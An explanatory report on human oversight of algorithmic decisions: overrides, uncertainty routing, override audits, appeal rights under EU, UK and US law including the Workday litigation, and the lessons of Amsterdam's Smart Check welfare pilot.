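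Written reasons are more useful if they state a fact and its source. A reviewer can check "The employer confirmed by phone that she left in March", but "flight risk" only restates the conclusion. But if the form is too burdensome, staff may use their discretion somewhere less visible, such as when entering the facts the model scores. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin saw discretion move to less visible places in their study of a police department and a criminal court, which Lee and colleagues cite.

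An office can instead send disagreements to a second reader. Suppose an official and the model disagree on 180 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the model is right in 108 of those (60%) and the official in the other 72. A second reader who picks the right answer 70% of the time would get 126 right, but one who does so 55% of the time would get 99, fewer than the model alone. A second reader is therefore worth having only if they are right more often than the model in the disputed cases. They should not know which answer came from the model, or they may side with their colleague. If all the staff share a bias, a second reader will often repeat it, and cases in which the official and the model make the same mistake will never reach the second reader.

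Judges vary a lot and their differences in skill seem to last, but an office can rarely gather enough evidence to reserve discretion for officials with a good track record. In the bail study, judges whose early cases put them one percentage point further behind the tool were, on average, 0.69 points further behind in later cases. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, which at the overall rate means about 110 overrides in three and a half years. If an official is right in 60% of overrides, an office needs about 200 with known outcomes for an 80% chance of telling that record from a coin toss. Few officials will ever reach that number. An office can't rely on seniority instead, because experience did not predict skill.

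Some offices could allow overrides in only one direction. A benefits office might let staff pay a claim the model would refuse, but not refuse a claim the model would pay. Because of selective labels, an office can check the results of lenient overrides but mostly not those of harsh ones. The rule would have a large effect in a court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges jailed people against the tool's recommendation in about 10% of all cases.

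Letting staff overturn only the model's refusals can still treat groups unequally. If the model refuses 100 valid claims from each of two groups and staff approve 30 from one group and 10 from the other, nobody is worse off than under the model alone, but the overrides have created a gap of 20 claims. One-way overrides also raise the total number of approvals. An office with a fixed budget may respond by making the model stricter, which hurts people whose refusals no official overturns. In child protection, it isn't obvious which direction is safer, because both a needless investigation and a missed danger can harm a child.

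An office can combine these rules. If it has no evidence yet that its staff's overrides help, it could start cautiously by requiring a written fact for a lenient override and a second reader for a harsh one.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another common proposal is to let the model handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to an official. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The first withholds the prediction when the model is uncertain, so the official decides alone. The second shows the prediction with a warning.

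Both need a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, a standard one is entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the predicted probability is 50%. An office that treats entropy above 0.9 as uncertain will send staff the cases with a predicted probability between about 32% and 68%.

Such a threshold can treat groups unequally, because models are often less certain about groups with fewer or patchier records. Suppose the model is uncertain about 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, the model wrongly refuses 5% of the creditworthy applicants it is certain about, and staff wrongly refuse 25% of the others.

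| Creditworthy applicants wrongly refused | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases, decided by the model | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 70% × 5% = 3.5% |
| Uncertain cases, decided by staff | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 30% × 25% = 7.5% |
| Total | 7% | 11% |

Group B does worse even though both the staff and the model treat similar cases alike. If staff are also biased and wrongly refuse 35% of B's uncertain cases, B's total rises to 14%.

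The model shouldn't necessarily decide everything. If it would have wrongly refused 30% of the uncertain cases in both groups, the totals without staff would be 7.5% and 12.5%, so unbiased staff help both groups and slightly narrow the gap. The office has to compare staff with the model specifically on the uncertain cases. Rambachan's New York results give some reason to expect people to do well on these cases, since judges seemed to have useful information about medium-risk defendants.

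Whether a person should overrule an uncertain model depends largely on why it is uncertain. If its training data included few people like this applicant, an official may be able to find out more, perhaps by asking for a missing payslip. If the outcome would be close to a coin toss even with all the information anyone could get, a person has no advantage over the model. The entropy formula can't distinguish these cases. It can also give a low value when the model is overconfident about a group it has little data on. The office should therefore check each group separately to see whether, for example, predictions of 80% come true about 80% of the time.

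Sargeant and colleagues argue that both approaches risk unlawful discrimination under British equality law, but that showing the prediction with a warning is easier to defend because nobody loses the benefit of the model. It is unclear whether warnings improve decisions, since people often misread them. The admissions experiment did not test this, because it varied which model's score officers saw, not what they knew about its uncertainty. An office that uses warnings should test them on its own staff and make sure flagged cases don't wait longer than others.

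### Why requiring a human decision can bring the bias back

Many laws and policies require a person to make or approve the final decision. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms in a 2022 article and argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then gives false reassurance and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for a faulty model because an official has nominally approved each result.

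Unrestricted overrides can also cancel the benefit of using a model. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 20% of a group's valid claims and the model would wrongly refuse 10%. The model improves on staff only in cases where they disagree, so if staff restore their own decision every time, the error rate returns to 20%. Any rule that allows fewer overrides keeps part of the improvement, but one group may bear most of the loss, as happened in Kentucky.

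Defenders of human oversight can point to errors that only a person could catch. The unusual bail decisions that Manchanda and colleagues checked in Harris County all had an explanation, which was often missing from the database. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the tool. Child-protection screeners were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. A person can also notice that a whole system has broken down, which a model scoring cases one at a time cannot.

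These replies show that some people oversee models well, but a blanket rule also applies to people who don't. Green would require agencies to justify using a model, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. He does not propose full automation. His demands are reasonable for any office, and they weaken the case for a legal rule that only requires a person to be present.

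### Auditing overrides

An office can find out whether its overrides help only if it records every case, including those in which the official agreed with the model. Ideally, officials enter their own decision before they see the model's result. Each record should include that first decision, the model's result and version, the final decision, the official's name, the reason for any override and, later, the outcome. The office also needs to know the affected person's group, but can store it separately so that officials don't see it.

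The next step is to count overrides by group and direction among people who received the same recommendation. A lender's log might look like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommended approval | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, staff refused | 20 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Model recommended refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, staff approved | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Approved if staff had followed the model | 400 of 500 = 80% | 200 of 300 = 67% |
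| Approved after overrides | 400 of 500 = 80% | 180 of 300 = 60% |

Overrides left A's approval rate unchanged and cut B's by nearly 7 points. The office should then repeat the count for each official and each branch. If every official treats the groups differently, the problem is shared. If the gap appears only when the office combines its branches, the cause may be the same as in Kentucky, where the people who overrode the model most often served more of one group.

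These counts show who gains and loses from overrides, but not whether the overrides were right. Comparing outcomes for people approved against the model's advice with outcomes for people approved in line with it does not show that either. In the bail study, defendants released against the tool's recommendation had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those released in line with it. But the tool had rated the first group as riskier, so a higher rate would be likely even if every override had been sensible.

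A fairer comparison uses the same approval rate for the person and the model. Suppose a loan officer approved 300 of 400 applicants. The office sets the model's cut-off so that it would also approve 300, and the two lists share 260 names. The officer therefore replaced 40 of the model's choices with 40 of her own, 10 of whom defaulted. Her replacements were an improvement only if more than 10 of the 40 she turned down would have defaulted. If 12% of borrowers with similar scores defaulted when her colleagues approved them, about 5 of those 40 would be expected to default. Her choices were therefore better only if those 40 would have defaulted at more than twice the expected rate.

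Forty swaps are too few to judge one officer, so the office should pool several officers or several years. Assigning cases to officials by rota also helps greatly. When Angelova and colleagues ignored the random assignment of cases and assumed only the best or the worst about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The office can run the same comparison for each group and each type of reason. If overrides based on an out-of-state address do no better than the model, staff should stop using that reason. If overrides based on a place in a treatment programme do better, the office can teach other staff to look for it and ask the supplier to add it to the model. Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who later committed misconduct, because judges who never hear how their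 cases turned out have little chance of learning which hunches to trust.

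## Giving the people affected a way to challenge the result

Officials can override a wrong result only if they notice it. The person affected often knows a fact the officials lack, for example that the earnings on file belong to someone else with the same name. An appeal lets that person give the fact to someone who can act on it. Most appeal systems exist to correct one official's judgement in one case, so an office that adopts a model has to adapt its appeal system to find errors that the model repeats.

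### What a workable appeal needs

People need to know about a model's prediction before they can challenge it. The office should tell them in the decision letter that it used a model, what the model predicted and how to appeal. Preferably, they should be able to appeal by phone as well as online.

They also need reasons specific enough to dispute, such as the exact earnings figure on file. When a score decides the case, the office can look for these reasons by rerunning the file with one fact changed. For example, a tenancy applicant might score 41 when the pass mark is 50, but would have scored 56 without a missed rent payment. The office should name that payment, because the applicant may be able to prove that the landlord recorded it wrongly. If several facts could each have changed the result, the office should list them all.

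The applicant then needs the data itself, including where each item came from and when. A wrong entry often starts with a credit agency or a former employer, and an applicant who doesn't know the source can't get the entry corrected. If only the office can obtain a record, the office should fetch it.

The reviewer should read the file and the new evidence, and write down a decision before seeing the score. Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice misleads people more when they see it before making their own judgment. Hiding the score stops the reviewer from starting with a number and looking for reasons to agree with it, but the review still isn't fully blind, because the reviewer knows that anyone who appeals was refused. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result.

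A penalty should normally wait until the review is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. Six years later, the Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits.

Delaying a decision until an appeal is heard can cost money. Suppose 300 people appeal against the loss of £400 a month, reviews take two months, and 120 appeals succeed. Continuing everyone's payments during the reviews means paying £144,000 to the 180 people who lose, or £1,200 for each person spared two months without the money. If reviews took two weeks, the cost would be about £300 for each successful appeal, so the cheapest way to protect people is to decide quickly. Some decisions can't wait, such as removing a child from immediate danger, and an employer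 can't hold a job open indefinitely. In these cases, a fast review afterwards is the best available substitute.

Finally, a successful appeal should start a search for similar cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, appeals corrected 120 of about 896 errors, or 13%. Suppose 30 of those appeals each revealed a different fault, and each fault had also affected five people who did not appeal. Correcting those cases would fix another 150 errors without any more appeals, raising the share of errors corrected to 30%.

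### Who appeals

Few people use the appeal rights they have. The health research organisation KFF found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance that year. About 82% of those appeals at least partly succeeded.

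These figures cover all kinds of denials, most of which had nothing to do with a learned model. Some marketplace denials also cost the patient nothing, so there was no reason to appeal. And people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a success rate of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the unchallenged denials were wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly all the errors were among the 12% of denials that were appealed.

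Some people don't challenge a decision because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults did not know they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

The people who appeal are also not a random sample. In a 2022 article on property-tax valuations, Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard used appeal records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, and found that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and that they got smaller reductions when they won. Clearer letters and free help with appeals should narrow that gap, but an office can't assume they will close it. For the most damaging decisions, reviewing every case is safer than waiting for people to appeal.

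### European Union law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, as it might for benefits, the GDPR requires suitable safeguards but leaves the details to that law. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive.

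The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a lender can have an employee approve whatever a credit agency's score implies. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A person refused a loan had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this rule, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no remedy, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the score worked.

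The ruling doesn't define how strongly an official must rely on a model's recommendations for it to apply. Applying it to an official who departs from a quarter of them is much harder than applying it to one who departs from none.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The court held that people are entitled to know, in a concise and intelligible form, how their own data led to the result. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, but it may be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result, as was done for the tenancy applicant above. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then decides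 how much the person may see.

The Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

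None of those duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter.

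Article 86, in the Act's ninth chapter, gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them and of the decision's main elements. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so on its wording this right seems to apply already. However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. An organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right covers nothing until then, which courts will have to settle. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

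### The United Kingdom's 2025 change

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions to make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

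A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording is better than the old one for a claimant whose caseworker merely clicked "accept", because the test is now what the caseworker contributed. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow the protection without a new Act. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them.

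### Mobley v. Workday

People in the United States have no general right to contest an automated decision. They mostly rely on discrimination law, and a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, shows how much they must find out before making a claim.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools, and every one rejected him. According to HR Dive, he inferred that software was responsible because rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their own hiring.

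In July 2024, the court in the Workday case held that a software supplier can be liable under federal discrimination law as an employer's agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In May 2025, it let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, according to Proskauer. About 15,000 have joined. Many of the others may not have been eligible, but the small share who joined fits the pattern in insurance appeals.

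In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of those customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday. The people suing therefore had neither the test results nor the data to run their own tests.

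In June, the trial judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. She also held that the company is directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She let a disability claim proceed too, which alleges that the software can penalise signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave. She dismissed one applicant's new race claim because it was added without the court's permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against an earlier ruling on age discrimination, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

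No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse wider group claims, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It says that 112 of the employers involved had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same silence or rejection from both groups. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it.

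Some of these arguments may be right. An applicant can't tell a rejection by software from one by a busy recruiter, which is why notice matters. If employers had been required to tell each applicant whether the software scored them, much of this dispute would not have arisen.

### California's rules and the federal retreat

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated systems. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and allow a court to consider whether an employer tested for bias. Employers cannot escape liability by blaming the software (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). These rules help someone who is already suing, but they don't give applicants or employees a way to appeal a decision.

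California's privacy regulations go part of the way towards giving people a way to challenge automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters must give notice beforehand and explain the result on request. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination, which a rejected applicant can't easily check. The regulations don't apply to public agencies.

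The federal government has withdrawn from cases about unintended discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. President Trump told agencies in an April 2025 executive order to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but it later told its staff to close pending complaints based only on unintended effects. Federal statute still forbids unjustified effects of this kind in employment, so applicants can sue without the commission's help.

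Someone harmed by a public service may be worse off. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintended racial discrimination by bodies it funds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not enforce such rules themselves, so nobody can now enforce them against those bodies.

Credit is an exception to the American pattern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal. Under the Act's regulations, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

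### What an official's signature changes

Some of these rights disappear once a person takes part in the decision, and others don't.

| Rule | What the person can get | Does it apply if an official signs? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Only if the signature is nominal or the decision draws strongly on a score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | Yes |
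| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Only if the official's involvement is not meaningful |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Only if the official does not properly review the case or cannot change the result |
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | Yes |
| US employment discrimination law | A remedy after proving discrimination in court | Yes |

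Courts can examine whether human review of a decision was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence that the review was more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

But those drivers had a union-backed legal campaign behind them. A claimant acting alone can't tell whether an official spent 20 minutes or 10 seconds on the file. The office can, and the GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complied. Besides overrides, its logs should record how long officials spend on each case and what else they read. If an official agreed with 2,000 results in a row after spending 15 seconds on each, the office should treat those decisions as automated.

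Even a right to challenge that still applies after a person signs off on the decision may not reveal bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer who is refused a loan on a bank's website. She may know that software decided, but she can't see whether it refuses women more often than men, and a correct explanation of her own case wouldn't tell her. Individual appeals are good at finding factual errors, but an unwarranted disparity only shows up in the deciding office's figures for whole groups. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's 2026 amendment widens the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, which should make those figures easier to produce.

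### Whether appeal rights deter useful models

Every appeal takes staff time, and too many can overwhelm the system. After auditors began reclaiming large numbers of Medicare payments from American hospitals, the queue for hearings grew to more than 800,000 cases, although the law set a limit of 90 days. People may also appeal just to keep a payment going, or use detailed explanations of decisions to learn how to cheat. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

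Many of these rights cover only automated decisions, so an office can avoid them by having staff make the decisions, even if the staff are more biased than the model. The law then discourages the fairer option, and people the staff turn down have no better chance of appeal than before.

Suppose a model saves ten minutes on each of 50,000 claims a year, or about 8,300 hours. Suppose also that clearer letters triple appeals from 300 to 900, and that each appeal takes three hours. The 600 extra appeals use 1,800 hours, a little over a fifth of the time saved. If the model saved only two minutes per claim, the extra appeals would take more time than it saved, and the office would need a better reason to use it, such as fewer errors. Robodebt looked efficient largely because the department had stopped checking its results and left that work to the people accused of owing money.

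An office can limit the work appeals create without weakening the right to appeal. Staff can correct a wrong date of birth by phone instead of holding a hearing, and one search for similar cases can replace hundreds of separate appeals. Fraud investigators can withhold the signals that would help someone cheat while disclosing the recorded facts a person needs to correct. Appeals made only to delay a penalty are less of a problem when reviews take only two weeks.

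The law is wrong to treat human and automated decisions differently. People should get the same notice, reasons and review whether a person or a model decided. An office can provide these without waiting for legislation. Doing so removes the incentive to add a nominal human signature to a model's decision, and it lets the office compare successful appeals against its staff with those against the model. Some models will still not be worth the expense, particularly in small offices where the same two people would have to handle both claims and appeals.

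## Running a pilot, watching it and stopping it

A pilot can show how a model performs once its results affect people, which old files and shadow runs can't. It needs only a limited number of real cases, provided the office can compare the model with its staff and is prepared to stop the pilot. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model the city hoped would replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. The city prepared with unusual care and shared the model and its test results with journalists, so outsiders can see in detail what went wrong.

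### How the city built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

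Smart Check scored each application on 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score.

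Being able to read the model did not make its training label more reliable. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether staff had judged each case "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted this judgement was open to interpretation. If staff had judged non-Dutch people more harshly, the model would learn to do the same.

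Staff had also marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a score means something different in ordinary work. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of ordinary applications do. Among training cases that scored 0.56, 56 merited investigation for every 44 that didn't. In ordinary work, cases that merit investigation are about 13 times rarer relative to those that don't, so at the same score there would be only about 4 for every 44 that don't. An application at the 0.56 cut-off would then have a 9% chance of meriting investigation, and the cut-off would have to be about 0.94 to bring that chance back to 56%.

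### One model, two opposite verdicts

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's error rates by nationality. The table shows these rates as errors per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation | 470 | 597 |
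| Did not merit investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False-positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so by that measure the model looked unfair to the Dutch. The two measures can conflict because the share of applications with problems differs between the groups.

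Base rates don't explain the whole gap, though. The figures imply that the model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation and only 44% of the Dutch ones, a gap of about 15 points. Among applications that were in order, non-Dutch people were about 18 points more likely to be flagged. If the labels are right, most of the raw gap of 18 points was therefore unwarranted disparity.

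If the labels are wrong, the flags could be less reliable than they appear. Suppose investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, and about one in ten of the apparently correct flags on them was a mistake. Flags would then be equally unreliable for both groups, and the apparent unfairness to Dutch applicants would disappear.

The city chose a third measure, the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The rates were 13.70% for Dutch applicants and 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants, which is about 30% higher. Equalising the rates would not have given people with sound applications equal treatment. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, the false-positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because fewer non-Dutch applications were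 sound.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against different groups. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

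### Correcting the nationality gap

The city tried to fix the model by reweighting its training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. Suppose staff had marked 60 of 100 non-Western cases as worth investigating, but only 40 of 100 Western ones. If each marked non-Western case counts as 0.83 of a case and each marked Western case as 1.25, both groups have 50 marked cases. Swapping the two weights for the unmarked cases brings those to 50 per group too. Inputs that merely reveal nationality are then much less useful to the model.

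In testing, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's online Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

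However, the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and that this gap widened after the reweighting. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

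### What happened in the live pilot

The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own pages, it began in April.

The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that were justified stayed close to the caseworkers' rate. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low, which is consistent with the difference between the training cases and ordinary applications. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias reversed.

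Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The difference would have a z-score of about 1.4, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the final bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account.

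A well-designed pilot could have settled that disagreement. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during this pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but the Algorithm Register describes staff who checked applications after the model had flagged them and who could refer others it had not flagged. Checking flagged applications can stop a mistaken investigation, but it doesn't show whom a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

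The city could still compare the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, but the applicants or the investigators' standards may have changed since. For example, if investigations rise from one year to the next, the model may be the cause, or more people may be making mistakes on a new form.

The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November. The city had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, and the team could not provide it. No pilot could have met that condition, because a sample always leaves some doubt.

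### Keeping a comparison group

A better pilot would leave a random share of applications to caseworkers. A computer can assign each application at random when it arrives, before anyone reads it, so staff can't steer difficult cases to one group. The investigators who decide whether a flag was justified should not know whether it came from a caseworker or the model.

Amsterdam's figures suggest how long this would take. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and a little over half of those investigations find nothing, they needlessly investigate about 4% of all applicants. If the model halved that to 2%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 1,140 applications each for the model and the caseworkers, by the formula used earlier for selection rates. That is about 2,280 in total, more than the 1,600 in Amsterdam's pilot. Checking men and women separately would require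 about 4,550 in total, which would take between 9 and 14 months at the pilot's pace, depending on which dates are right. Checking smaller groups would take longer.

Splitting applications evenly between staff and the model gives the most information. If staff handled only a fifth of them, the pilot would need about 56% more applications for the same precision. An office that adopts the model afterwards should still leave a small random share to staff. Otherwise it will no longer be able to compare the two, and it will eventually lose the people who know how to do the work.

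### Reviewing cases at random

The office also needs to review a random sample of applications whatever their score. When investigators look only at flagged cases, they can't learn how many bad applications the model misses, or in which groups.

El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, recommend continuous random samples for another reason. Their advice, written for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, was prompted by Rotterdam's welfare model. Like the police patrols described earlier, welfare investigations can produce records that seem to justify investigating the same groups again. Random checks counter this by showing how common errors are in groups that are seldom investigated.

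Such a sample gives only rough figures at first. Suppose reviewers check 600 random applications and find 42 that merited investigation, and the model had flagged 24 of them. It missed the other 18, or 43%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. If the 42 are split equally between two groups, the margin for each group is about 21 points, so only a very large difference between the groups would be visible.

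Random investigation also burdens people whom nobody suspects. The office can reduce this burden by reviewing the papers without a home visit and without consequences for the applicant, as Amsterdam did in its first test. However, reviewers will then miss errors that only a visit would reveal.

### Setting limits before the pilot starts

Before the first live case, the office should write down what it will measure, how often, and which result will make it pause or stop. If it waits until results come in, the people who built the model will be tempted to explain away a bad one, and the model's opponents will treat any gap in the results as proof against it. The limits below are examples for an office with about 125 applications a week.

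| Check | When | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications flagged | Every two weeks | More than 30 of 250, when staff would flag about 18 | Pause and find the cause |
| Needless investigations in each group, model against staff | Five times in the pilot | Model worse, with z above 2.41 | Stop |
| The same comparison, with its margin of error | At the end | Model could be more than 2 points worse for any group | Do not adopt yet |
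| Mix of scores | Monthly | Drift index above 0.25 | Pause and find the cause |

The first check is quick because every application counts towards it. If the true flag rate is 7%, chance would almost never produce more than 30 flags in 250 applications. A model that flagged 15% would exceed that limit in roughly nine fortnights out of ten.

The second check uses 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96 because the office looks at the results five times. With a limit of 1.96 each time, a model no worse than the staff would have about a 14% chance of showing a significant difference in either direction at least once. The higher limit lowers that chance to 5%. An office that checks many groups needs an even stricter limit.

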